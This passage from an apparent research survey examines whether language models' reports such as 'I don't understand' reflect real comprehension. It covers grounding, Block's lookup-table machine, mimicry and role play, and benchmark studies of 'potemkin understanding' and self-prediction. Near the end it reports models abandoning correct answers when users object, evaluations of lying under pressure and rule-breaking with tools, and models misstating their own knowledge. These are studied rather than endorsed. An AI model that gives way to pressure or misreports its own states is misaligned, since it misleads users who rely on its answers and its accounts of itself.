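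Coelho Mollo and Millière also deny that training on images or action is necessary or sufficient for grounding. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a model that learns to predict these recordings. The model would connect the word "football" to the sight of a pitch and the movements of a kick, but it would still be learning from data that others had gathered. Harnad could reply that his proposal grounds words through a history of interacting with objects, which a robot that learned by handling things would have and this model would not. Images would do less to ground "confused" than "football". Pictures of puzzled faces might help ground the word as it applies to other people, but they would not help a model recognize when it was confused itself.

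### A word for the speaker's own state

Harnad asked ChatGPT what an "insentient zombie", a being with no feelings, could mean when it described feelings in exactly the words a person would use. ChatGPT wrote several paragraphs about brain imaging and the reliability of reports, but did not say what the zombie could mean.

Harnad argues that learning a category requires examples of things outside it as well as inside it. People can learn what it feels like to see green because they also know what it feels like to see red. He thinks feeling in general is different, because nobody has ever felt what it is like not to feel anything. By this standard, felt confusion is an ordinary category for people, who are confused only some of the time. A system without feelings would have no examples of it. It could learn the word only from definitions, which would eventually rely on the word "feel", and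 it could not ground that word either. On Harnad's account, its report of felt confusion would therefore be meaningless. On Mandelkern and Linzen's account, the word might still inherit its reference, but the report would then be false, so neither account would make it evidence of felt confusion.

If "I don't understand" means only that the speaker has failed to interpret a message, a machine can have examples of both success and failure. Suppose that one of the islanders sends a garbled message and the octopus replies "I don't understand". The octopus has never encountered a coconut, but it has encountered messages in which it could find no pattern. Whether its words are connected to those failures depends on why it sent them, which the islanders can't tell from the reply. It may have sent them because it could make nothing of the message, or because the islanders used to send those words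 after messages like that one.

A teacher can teach someone a word for a state that only the learner is in. Adults do this when they correct a child's mistaken "I get it", and a trainer can likewise compare a machine's "I understand" with its answer. But to report a failure before anyone has seen the answer, the system needs something inside it that differs between success and failure. In Harnad's proposal, detectors pick things out from sensory patterns, and a failed interpretation leaves no pattern on a camera. The proposal would need to be extended to include detectors of the system's own processing. The search in which SHRDLU found three pyramids was a crude detector of this kind. Finding out whether language models have anything similar requires measurements inside them.

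### Whether a reliable link to failure is enough

Suppose developers reward a model for outputting "I don't understand" after messages it has misinterpreted. After training, it does so for 80% of those messages and 5% of the others. The phrase is 16 times as likely after a misinterpreted message, so it is a good sign of misunderstanding. It is less clear that the phrase means the model has misunderstood.

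Training a machine to say "I don't understand" gives the phrase a function, so saying it unnecessarily is an error, just as it is an error when an edge-detecting neuron fires and there is no edge. But a car's oil warning light also has a function and can be wrong. Drivers rely on the light as an instrument, whereas they rely on a mechanic as someone telling them something.

The model may also have learned to use the phrase in response to long messages, like the machine with the 200-word rule, or to rare words, rather than to misinterpretation. Experimenters could check this with short, plain messages that the model misreads. If the phrase appears after these and not after long messages that the model has interpreted correctly, that is a good reason to think it is about misinterpretation. If it appears mainly after long messages, it is closer to a report of length.

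Even if a model's "I don't understand" is linked to real failures of understanding, the phrase might work no differently from an arbitrary signal such as "blue". A model that has learned the phrase as a single signal need not connect it with other uses of "understand", as in "She didn't understand the lecture". Harnad says that names which don't combine into sentences are only "an inert taxonomy". Language models already combine words very well, but they would still need to connect this signal with the rest of their language. A model that did so should also be able to identify the part it had misread, say what information would help, and judge whether someone else would be likely to misread it too. The phrase's link to failure and its connection with other language would then support each other, although neither seems to be enough alone.

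This kind of training also weakens one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's arguments. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the community's texts had the same statistical patterns as English texts, a model trained on them would learn the same weights (its adjustable internal numbers), so they conclude that a model's output doesn't depend on meaning. But if "I don't understand" meant "I understand perfectly" in this community, its trainers would reward the phrase after successes instead of failures, and the weights would be different.

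Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still say that the model doesn't intend to tell anyone anything. But on their account, a speaker doesn't have to think explicitly about communicating. She implicitly intends to assert something if the thought of it explains her words. If a model's internal representation of its own failure explained why it produced "I don't understand", the model would come close to meeting this condition. They would probably deny that the representation was a thought, because they hold that models can't acquire concepts from their training data. Their argument is weaker for a concept of the model's own failures than for a concept of coconuts, because the failures occur in the model itself.

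A machine could therefore mean something by "I don't understand" and very little by most of its other words. If the octopus learned to send that phrase whenever it could not interpret a message, it might mean the phrase and nothing else it sent. The islanders would then have good evidence that it had failed to interpret a particular message, but hardly any that it knew what coconuts were.

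## Explaining the report without comprehension: stored answers, imitation and training

Anyone talking to a machine has to work out why it said "I don't understand", because a machine that comprehends nothing could say the same thing. It could be giving a stored answer, imitating people, or using words that its training favored because users like them.

### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described the extreme case of stored answers. Programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keep those in which one party's lines all make sense. They might give that party a personality by writing what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When an examiner types a first line, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second line. When the examiner replies, the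 machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines and prints a fourth, and so on.

This machine could pass any oral examination of up to an hour. If the examiner asked whether it understood, it might print "Of course I do, dear", because a programmer thought Aunt Bertha would say so. If the examiner's line was ambiguous, it could print "Which pyramid do you mean?", because a programmer had noticed the ambiguity years earlier. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers, who thought of and wrote down any clever pun it prints.

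Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. In another of his examples, Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius, but he is copying each grandmaster's moves against the other, so his games are no evidence of his own ability. Block did not require the processing to resemble a human's, and would call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked very differently. His claim is narrower than Searle's, since it excludes only one very simple kind of program.

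### The size of the table

Suppose that 10,000 lines would make sense at each turn of a conversation, and that the conversation lasts 20 turns. The number of possible conversations is

10,000²⁰ = (10⁴)²⁰ = 10⁸⁰

which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block's own estimate was much higher. He assumed 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and about 100 sentences in an hour, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. He also described a more economical machine that stores a branching tree, with one reply to each thing the examiner might say. Only the examiner's lines then multiply. If the examiner takes half the turns, the first total falls to 10⁴⁰ and Block's to 10⁷⁵⁰.

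Block replied that the machine only had to be logically possible. He was attacking the view that intelligence is just the capacity to give sensible replies, and one imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition. That is a fair answer to someone who holds that view, but an observer with a real machine has to decide between explanations that could be true of it.

In *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2006) accepts Block's point in principle but assumes that the machine has to fit inside the universe, and works out how long a conversation a stored table could then cover. Each extra bit of information in a conversation doubles the number of possible conversations, so a table of S bits can cover conversations of only about log₂ S bits. Shieber estimates that the universe can hold about 10¹²⁰ bits and generously rounds this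 up to 10²⁰⁰. A table that size could cover conversations of about 670 bits. At roughly five bits per English word, that is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. The 10⁸⁰ conversations in the first example would fit within these limits, but only because the example allows just 10,000 lines, far too few for an examiner who can type anything.

Every part of the table must also be close enough to search in time, since no signal travels faster than light. With this limit added, Shieber (2014) calculates in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* that the longest test a memorizing machine could pass is about 27 seconds, even if it stored one bit in every Planck volume, a unit of space far smaller than an atom. A machine with a radius of one mile that stored a trillion bits per cubic centimetre could pass a test of at most 5.6 seconds.

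A machine could still pass a single test by luck, so Shieber recommends many. If a machine can handle at most half of all possible conversations, the chance that it would handle more than three quarters of 1,000 conversations picked at random is about 1 in 10²⁷. But real examiners don't pick at random. They tend to ask obvious questions, which a designer can prepare for. Block suggested that a machine with a modest set of stored replies and some of ELIZA's tricks might do as well as most people, who get bored and stop paying attention. Shieber's figures rule out a complete table of replies, but they don't rule out passing with a partial table when the examiner asks obvious questions.

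In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) claims only that Block's argument against the test fails and leaves open whether a different one would succeed. Daniel Dennett, whom Shieber quotes, went further, calling the test "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking" and complaining about the endless arguments over imaginary counterexamples. The size calculation supports Shieber's more modest position. A long, unpredictable conversation is excellent evidence that a machine isn't reading from a table, but the machine may have some other way of conversing without comprehension.

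McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions whether the table would lack intelligence. Suppose scientists write a program that models a human mind, and a second program automatically converts it into a table of its replies, including the pause before each one. McDermott argues that we should credit the table with whatever mental states we credited to the original program, because the table is only an optimised version of it. This seems doubtful, because any understanding might have occurred while the second program worked out the replies, which would make the table more like a recording. But the argument does show that calling the table a "toaster" is a judgement about where it came from as well as how it works.

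Language models are far too small to be Block's machine. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. By Shieber's reasoning, a complete table of that size would cover about nine words of conversation. But storing the words "I understand" takes almost no space. The size reply therefore supports treating a long conversation as evidence of comprehension, but not a stock phrase.

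### How the words get into a language model

Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. The model predicts the next word or piece of a word, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make the one that came next more probable. Much of this text records people understanding things or failing to. On a homework forum, for example, one person writes "I'm confused about step two" and another asks "Do you mean the second equation?" From many such examples, the model learns what people write when they are confused and what usually comes before it.

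Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) point out in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* that the first stage of training rewards only similarity to human text. If people had written different things about the same world, the model would too.

Developers then train the model on sample conversations in which a person or another model has written the assistant's side. From these, the model learns to reply as a single speaker who says "I", and it can also learn verbal habits, such as opening with "I understand that you'd like to change your booking".

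Preference training comes next. In a common version, people compare two answers to the same message and choose the better one. A second network learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the language model so that its answers score well with that network. The raters can often check whether an answer is right, but not whether anything in the model corresponds to "I understand how frustrating this is". If they like the phrase anyway, training will make it more frequent, including after messages that the model has misread. Raters may also prefer a confident guess to a clarifying question when they don't see how the conversation continues, which would make the model ask for clarification less often, even when it needs it.

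Finally, companies publish instructions for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude both call for clarifying questions when a request is really ambiguous, and for honesty about uncertainty. Developers can use such documents to write training examples and grade answers. A model may therefore ask "Which file do you mean?" partly because a company decided that it should ask instead of guessing. That decision explains why the model asks questions at all, but not how it picks out the messages that could refer to more than one file, which is the part that bears on comprehension.

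Encouraging a model to ask can also make its questions less informative. Suppose that a model asks for clarification after 20% of ambiguous messages and 2% of clear ones, a likelihood ratio of 10. Its developers reward asking, and it now asks after 80% of ambiguous messages and 40% of clear ones. It catches four times as many ambiguities as before, but the ratio has fallen to 2, so each question is much weaker evidence that the message was ambiguous. (The figures are invented.)

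### Copied signs

Behaviour that is a good sign of something in people may be a poor sign of it in a system that copied the behaviour from them. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call this the gaming problem, and their concern is sentience, the capacity to feel. A language model's training text describes pain and what people take to be signs of it, so the model can produce those signs whether or not it feels anything. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive.

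Schwitzgebel and Pober make the argument more precise with a general account of mimicry, which involves an original, a mimic and a receiver. Monarch butterflies have a wing pattern that is a sign of their toxicity, and predators avoid it. Viceroy butterflies evolved a similar pattern because it kept predators away too. Since the best explanation of the viceroy's pattern is how predators react to it, the pattern alone is no reason to think that the viceroy is toxic.

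People who say "hello" normally intend to greet someone, but a toy that says "hello" when a child switches it on does so because its designers expected children to hear a greeting. Schwitzgebel and Pober extend this point to a chatbot that correctly names Sacramento as the capital of California. A person's answer would show that the person knew this, but the chatbot's answer resembles text by people who knew it, and its developers wanted users to find it meaningful. The argument applies at least as well when a chatbot says "I understand".

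Children also learn words by copying. The difference, according to Schwitzgebel and Pober, is that a child who sees a new object and repeats its name usually does so because she has realised what the word refers to. Although she copies the sound, her knowledge of what it refers to explains why she makes it then.

On this account, two speakers can behave equally well and still warrant different conclusions. Schwitzgebel and Pober would assume by default that an alien who stepped out of a spaceship and greeted them was conscious, but would not assume this about a robot designed to greet people. *Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* rejects such caution, arguing that anyone who suspends judgement about a perfect mimic should also suspend judgement about other people. However, the two cases differ because nobody designed other people to resemble conscious beings for an audience.

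Like other cases of explaining away, the mimicry argument only removes a reason to believe that the mimic has the trait. Schwitzgebel and Pober also accept that developers can reward models for correct answers and successful actions, which makes the models less than pure mimics, but they still think imitation is the main reason models produce sentences we can interpret. They are probably right about the wording of a report, but less clearly right about when it appears, particularly in models trained heavily on tasks with checkable results.

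### When imitation requires the real thing

A mimic may also produce the sign by acquiring the trait itself. Schwitzgebel and Pober describe a butterfly for which the easiest way to grow the monarch's pattern is to make a toxic chemical. They add that Block's machine could never have evolved, because the obvious way to behave for a long time as if you have a memory is to have one.

Predicting what comprehending people will write may itself require comprehension. If the training text contains a student's faulty proof and a tutor's reply that begins "I follow you as far as line four, but", the model has to find what is wrong with line five to predict the rest of the sentence. Copying a stock phrase won't help, because other tutors who began sentences this way weren't writing about this proof. Imitation of wording alone could explain a bare "I understand", but the more specific a report is,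 the harder it is to explain this way.

This reply is strong if comprehension means correct use. It is weaker as a defence of the model's reports about itself, because a model trained to predict human text learns what confuses people, which may differ from what confuses the model. A model might be able to interpret a dense contract that would baffle most readers, but misread a simple question about the letters in a word. If it imitates people faithfully, it will report confusion about the contract and none about the letters, and be wrong both times. It would have to know a lot about people to make these mistakes, so its reports would be some evidence of general comprehension, but very poor evidence of local comprehension of the contract or the question.

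Later training can bring a model's reports closer to its own failures. Suppose that developers give a model 1 point for carrying out a request correctly and deduct 0.1 points for each clarifying question, and that the user's answer always removes the misunderstanding. If the model's chance of misunderstanding is p, then

expected score without asking = 1 − p

expected score after asking = 1 − 0.1 = 0.9

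so asking pays only when p is greater than 10%. Training of this kind favours any internal state that tracks the model's own chance of misunderstanding, and it does so even though nobody has told the model to look for one. The words "Which file do you mean?" would still come from people, but the timing would come from the model's own record of success and failure.

Training need not produce such a state, however, because a cue such as the length of the request might work nearly as well.

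### Reports as lines in a play

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, suggests thinking of a chatbot as playing a part. In a 2023 paper, he and two colleagues illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. The chatbot says that it has thought of an object, and the user asks questions about it. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. But if the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well. It had said it had an object in mind, as a human player would, although it had not settled on one.

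A report of confusion could also be part of a role. If a user asks a model to play a bewildered tourist, it can output "I'm confused" about directions that it could paraphrase accurately. The helpful assistant that most users meet is also a role, so its reports may reflect what such an assistant would say rather than how well the model has interpreted the message. An observer could check this by keeping the message the same and changing the role. If the model reports confusion as a tourist but not as a taxi driver, the confusion was part of the tourist role.

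Role play is a good explanation of "Now I see!" but a poor one of a question that identifies exactly which clause is ambiguous, because some abilities are harder to fake than others. Block pointed out that a person can pretend to be in pain without being in pain, but that it is hard to see how something unintelligent could pretend perfectly to be intelligent. He invented his machine to show that this is possible, though the machine could not exist in any ordinary sense. An actor who improvises the part of a tax lawyer and answers every tax question correctly knows some tax law.

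Shanahan's account of role play leaves open the possibility of a mind. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), he imagines a community that spends time with AI agents and comes to treat them as fellow conscious beings. From the role-play standpoint, the agents are "mere" imitations of human behaviour, but he allows that researchers might find mechanisms behind the imitation that are functionally equivalent to those in the human brain. Those mechanisms could then explain both the character an agent plays and its ability to play it.

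Users may be pretending too. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that the outputs of current chatbots literally mean nothing, but that people treat them as meaningful in a game of make-believe. Almost anything can be a prop in such a game, whatever its maker intended. An actor playing Brutus could use a banana as the dagger. On this view, Weizenbaum's secretary was not necessarily deluded about ELIZA, because she could rationally imagine that it understood her while believing that it was only a program.

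People can learn facts through make-believe. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot learns where it is without believing that Italy is a boot. Similarly, a user who reads "I'm confused by your second paragraph" can pretend that the machine is confused, reread the paragraph and find that a sentence is missing. Mallory compares this to learning from a scientific instrument, which is close to treating the report as a symptom.

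The account fits this kind of everyday use well, but it works less well when a user sincerely asks a chatbot whether it really understands. The user is trying to step outside the game, but the chatbot's answer is still part of it. Mallory also accepts that some users are deluded about chatbots. Finding out how many would take surveys rather than philosophy of language.

### Removing the contamination

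To guard against imitation, the philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner suggested testing an AI for consciousness after keeping it away from what people say about the subject. Imitation could not easily explain why such an AI started to wonder whether its mind could survive the loss of its hardware. An equivalent test for comprehension would use a model trained on text without claims of understanding, admissions of confusion or requests for clarification.

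Developers can filter a narrow subject out of a model's training data. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues did this with text relevant to biological weapons, and the model remained largely ignorant of the subject without losing its other abilities. Talk about understanding is much harder to remove, because it occurs in novels, lessons, emails and almost every long conversation. A filter that caught "I'm confused" could miss "You've lost me" or "Come again?", and a filter broad enough to catch every such phrase would leave the model with very little ordinary dialogue to learn from.

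A positive result would also be more informative than a negative one. If the model invented its own signal for messages it couldn't interpret, that would be striking evidence that it detected its own failures. If it invented no signal, that would be little evidence that it didn't detect them, since a child who had never heard anyone say "I don't get it" might not say it either.

In 2023, Ethan Perez and Robert Long proposed training models to report accurately on themselves instead. Developers would ask a model many questions about itself whose answers they could check, reward it for correct answers, and then test it on kinds of questions left out of the training. If its accuracy carried over, its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as whether it has experiences, would deserve some weight. Perez and Long also wanted developers to avoid rewarding any particular answer to those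 questions. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues tried part of this by training models to predict their own behaviour, with some success on simple tasks.

Training for accuracy answers the mimicry argument more directly than filtering does. If developers reward "I'm not sure what you mean" only when the model has misread a message, the model comes to use the phrase partly because it has misread something, and not just because people use the phrase and others like to read it. But developers don't know the correct answer to a question such as "Can you understand anything at all?" Rewarding either "yes" or "no" would teach the model to agree with developers who hold that view.

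Developers cannot check a model's answer to the general question of whether it comprehends, so they would have to rely on accuracy carrying over from the questions they can check. Accuracy would carry over only if the model answered both kinds of question by the same means. A model might use information about its own states to predict its mistakes, and still answer the general question by repeating what people have written about machines.

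## Experiments that test claimed understanding against performance

To test whether a language model understands a concept, an observer can ask it to explain the concept and then apply it. A good explanation is better evidence than a bare "I understand", but recent experiments have found that models often explain concepts correctly and then fail to apply them.

### Why exams work on people

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, begin by asking why exams are a good test of people. A teacher can't check every haiku a student might write, so she asks for a definition and perhaps an example. They argue that this is enough because people misunderstand concepts in only a few predictable ways. A student who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

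To make this precise, let X be all the strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation f marks each string as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a smallest set S of strings for which the following holds:

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

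A person who gets the keystone questions right must have understood the concept. A model that gets them right but misinterprets the concept elsewhere has "potemkin understanding", named after Potemkin villages, which were supposedly facades with nothing behind them.

It follows that exams designed for people also work on language models if models misunderstand concepts only in the ways that people do, but this condition is stricter than necessary. An exam would still work on a model with misunderstandings that people don't have, as long as each one led to a wrong answer on the exam. Finding potemkins is therefore a reason to write different questions, not necessarily to stop examining models.

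### Defining and using 32 concepts

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. Mancoridis and colleagues then gave it a four-line poem about winter with the last word of the third line missing. The other lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost", and the third began "Lies a lonely cat, sitting". The missing word had to rhyme with "out", so "about" would have worked. GPT-4o chose "soft". When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it seemed to recognise that it doesn't. The model may have matched the wrong lines, since "soft" sounds rather like "frost" and "lost".

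The full benchmark covers 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Seven models defined each concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. Whenever a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers tested whether it could use the concept in three ways:

- Classifying: deciding whether an example is a true instance, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme.
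- Generating: producing an instance that meets extra conditions, such as using dialogue and including the word "gravity".
- Editing: changing an example so that it becomes an instance or stops being one.

The "potemkin rate", which is the rate of failure after a correct definition, was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. These figures are not all on the same scale. Someone who guesses will get half of the classification questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate for that task to make 1 equal to chance. The actual error rate was

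0.55 / 2 = 0.275

so the models misclassified about 27.5% of the examples. They failed 40% of the generating and editing tasks. (The conference version of the paper prints 0.44 as the overall figure for classifying, but its figures for the seven models average 0.55.)

In this experiment, a correct definition was very weak evidence that a model could use the concept. Models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time, and when they did, they succeeded at generating an instance 60% of the time. Even if every wrong definition had been followed by a failure, the overall success rate would have been 0.942 × 0.60, or about 57%. A correct definition therefore raised the probability of success by at most 3 or 4 percentage points, a likelihood ratio of about 1.15. The ratio is this low mainly because the models defined nearly everything correctly. Definitions might be more informative for obscure concepts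 that some models can't define.

The models also did worse in some subjects than in others, misclassifying on average about 21% of the examples in game theory and 35% of those about psychological biases. The examples of biases were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the correct answer was the majority vote of three psychologists. Whether the writer of a post shows "naive cynicism" is partly a matter of judgement, so some of the errors may be reasonable disagreements.

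When the models had to generate examples, they did much better on biases than on game theory, where Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every task. The game theory tasks included numerical conditions, and one required a three-by-three payoff table with a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. A student who understood Pareto optimality could easily get this wrong on the first attempt.

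### Models that grade their own answers

A model that misuses a concept might have a consistent but mistaken idea of it, or several ideas that conflict. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models generate five instances and five non-instances of each concept. In a separate conversation, they then asked the model that had produced each example whether it was an instance. The models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases, which the paper doubles and reports as 0.22.

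GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, compared with about 2% for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out its working in a reasoning trace before it answers. DeepSeek-R1 still failed about half of the editing tasks, so conflicting ideas are probably not the main reason for its failures.

The researchers also developed an automated procedure that doesn't need people to label examples:

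1. The model answers a question from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for language models.
2. If the answer is correct, the model writes five more questions that depend on the same concept and answers them.
3. It also writes a version of each answer with a subtle error.
4. In a new conversation, the same model grades the answers. Any grade that differs from the expected one counts as a potemkin.

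In one example, a Claude model correctly answered a question about second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, and correctly answered that they were third cousins. But the model marked this answer wrong when grading it.

The overall potemkin rate was 0.62, which means about 31% of the grades differed from the expected ones. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound, because the procedure misses cases where the model gives a wrong answer and then marks it correct. However, the procedure also counts some failures that have little to do with the concept. If the model tries to add a subtle error but the answer is still correct, marking it correct counts as a potemkin. The grading instructions also require the model to accept an answer only if all its reasoning is correct, so it may reject a right answer because of a small flaw.

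### Whether people would pass the same test

The keystone argument assumes that people who can define a concept can also use it. Mancoridis and colleagues did not test this. People wrote and labelled examples for the benchmark, but nobody took it. The paper says the tasks were "qualitatively" not too hard for people, and supports this with selected mistakes that someone who understood the concept would not make.

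GPT-4o explained that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third. When it was then asked for a possible third side for a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, it answered incorrectly, though any number between 5 and 9 would have been right. Someone who understood the theorem would rarely make this mistake, but a student who had only memorised it might. Turing described examiners using an oral examination to catch such students, so a correct definition doesn't always show understanding in people either. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people* makes the related point that exams don't always reflect students' true abilities. People also tend to overestimate how well they understand things.

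The missing comparison matters because the paper claims that models misunderstand concepts in ways people don't. If people who defined the concepts correctly also misclassified 20% of the examples, the models' 27.5% would not be especially strange, whereas a human rate of only 2% would make the claim much stronger.

Mancoridis and colleagues considered the objection that one definition is too short a test. In a simulation, they also required up to four correct classifications before testing the model on ten more. The share of concepts on which models got all ten right rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 when four correct classifications were also required. The researchers call this a modest gain, but the standard is strict, since a model that was right 91% of the time would get all ten right only about 40% of the time.

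### Whether newer models have the same problem

The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and language models have improved quickly since then. Later studies have found similar problems, but they used different tests, so we can't infer the potemkin rate of current models from them.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven models on familiar logic puzzles with small changes. The models often repeated the reasoning that suited the original puzzle, and newer models were only slightly better. This failure to detect that a known method no longer applies is a little different from failing to apply a concept.

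The most recent study, *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026), asked fifteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, to write short texts that followed between 1 and 12 rules, such as avoiding a certain letter or using exactly three paragraphs. A program checked every rule. With eight rules, the models followed each one about 41% of the time but followed all eight in only 5.7% of texts. GPT-5.5 did best, following about 80% of individual rules over the whole test, but with seven or more rules it followed all of them less than half the time.

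Vasileva also gave partial credit for near misses. If a rule requires 50 words, for example, a text of 48 words fails but scores about 0.96. Vasileva interprets a high partial score with a low pass rate as a sign that the model understood the rule but didn't keep to it while writing. The difference between the partial score and the pass rate was about 7 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 28 for the older Llama 3.1 405B. Partial credit is only a rough measure of comprehension, because a text can partly satisfy a rule by accident. But the result suggests another explanation for some of the potemkins. A model may understand what a paradox is but fail to write one that uses dialogue and contains the word "gravity", because it loses track of one of the conditions.

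Reasoning traces don't always help models catch errors. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) asked models to judge definitions, some of which the researchers had falsified. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a falsified definition that at least one other model rejected. One definition described a standby element as taking over when a failure occurs, but left out that the failure has to be in the primary element. The paper suggests that the reasoning models knew enough about the subject to fill in the missing phrase without treating the omission as an error. In other cases, the reasoning trace mentioned the problem, but the model still accepted the definition. The paper acknowledges that people would also find such errors hard to spot.

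### Answering questions about beliefs and acting on them

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, 2026) compares what models say about other people's beliefs with how they act on them. In a text-based game, the model and its teammate B play against C and D. The model reads a description of players entering and leaving a room and moving objects between containers. It then learns which player will have to name the contents of one container, and that a correct answer earns a point. Before that player answers, the model can ask or tell another player what is in a container, with a half-point penalty, or pass with no penalty. If B has to answer, telling B is worthwhile only when B would otherwise get it wrong.

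In one scenario, C puts an orange in the bag, B leaves, and then C leaves. B will have to say what is in the bag. B saw the orange go in and nobody has moved it, so the model should pass rather than tell B. Claude Opus 4.6 wasted half a point telling B about the orange when it had no reasoning trace, but with one it worked out that B already knew and passed.

Ackerman also gave models the same kind of scenario and asked what B believed was in the container. Without reasoning traces, six models answered correctly 99.7% of the time when B's belief was false. But when seven models, including those six, had to decide whether to tell B, they chose correctly only 64.3% of the time. Always telling or always passing would have scored 50%. GPT-5.2 chose correctly 98.3% of the time, while the rest scored between 53% and 63%.

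Comparing these two percentages somewhat exaggerates the gap, because they cover different scenarios. The question about B's belief used only cases where B was wrong, whereas many of the bad decisions were unnecessary messages to a teammate who was right. The gap was also much smaller in a similar task about whether B knew what was in the container. The models answered that question correctly 95.0% of the time and acted correctly 89.3% of the time.

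The models' accuracy on decisions about false beliefs rose to 97.4% when Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. Reasoning traces had a similar effect, and the best models that used them were nearly perfect on every task. The models could therefore follow the rules and act on a belief once the text stated it. Asking "What does B believe?" may provide some of the same help, because it points the model to B's belief, which a model choosing an action must first identify as relevant.

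Models answered and acted poorly when the question was about their own knowledge. If the model's character had left the room while others stayed inside, someone might have moved the object, so the model should have asked its teammate. Without reasoning traces, models were right 61.5% of the time about whether they knew for certain what was in the container, and chose the right action 53.2% of the time. These errors are closer to a false "I understand" than the mistakes about B, because the models often made wrong claims about their own knowledge.

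Ackerman tested ten people on the game, and they did well on all the tasks. He recruited them through online groups about AI alignment and doesn't claim they were typical. But their results show that the scenarios were clear enough to solve, which Mancoridis and colleagues could not show for their benchmark.

### Why a failure to apply a concept is not proof of no understanding

These experiments are good evidence that a model can explain a concept correctly without being able to use it, but much weaker evidence that the model understands nothing.

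After defining a concept correctly, the models generated a valid instance of it 60% of the time, and nobody produces a Shakespearean sonnet or a game with a particular equilibrium by guessing. If comprehension means correct use, this is evidence that the models partly understood many of the concepts. *Potemkin Understanding* leaves little room for partial understanding, because a single wrong judgement makes an interpretation different from f*. By that standard, a poet who miscounts the syllables in one haiku doesn't understand what a haiku is. We would normally call that a slip, especially if the poet acknowledged the mistake when someone pointed it out.

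GPT-4o's rhyme is hard to classify in this way. Mancoridis and colleagues treat its later answer about "out" and "soft" as a sign of incoherence, but the answer also suggests that the model had the information it needed and failed to use it when filling in the poem. That failure matters to anyone relying on the model, but it differs from not knowing what a rhyme is.

Zhang's *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) gives a similar example but draws a more pessimistic conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4 claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. But when asked how to compare decimals, it explained the method correctly, used these two numbers as an example, and concluded that 9.90 is larger. Zhang argues that models learn to describe procedures and to carry them out as separate patterns, and that training them to predict text gives them no way to connect the two. However, Claude got the comparison right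 when it wrote out the method, which suggests that a written explanation can guide the answer. Ackerman's results with reasoning traces also suggest this. Zhang regards writing out the steps as a workaround rather than a solution, and did not test reasoning models, leaving that to future work.

Failure in one area also does not show that a model lacks comprehension in general. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) credits current models with "substantial functional understanding in bounded domains" but denies that they have human-like, experiential understanding. Someone who agrees with Searle would reject even this limited claim, even if the models never failed.

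### What models say about their own behaviour

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to report on their own behaviour, which defining a haiku does not require, and compared the reports with what the models did. They tested six smaller models and three leading ones, the latter both with and without reasoning, for 12 entries in all. Nine evaluations covered behaviour such as lying under pressure and breaking rules while using tools.

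One evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each exam subject when the user objected. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never do this. It underestimated how often it gave way, and because its prediction was the same for every subject, it also failed to identify the subjects in which it gave way most often.

The researchers correlated several kinds of prediction with each model's measured behaviour across situations.

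| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's report about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's report about itself, after seeing its past results | 0.19 |
| The model's report about itself, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the items | 0.28 |
| Other models' reports about themselves, after seeing the items | 0.35 |
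| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

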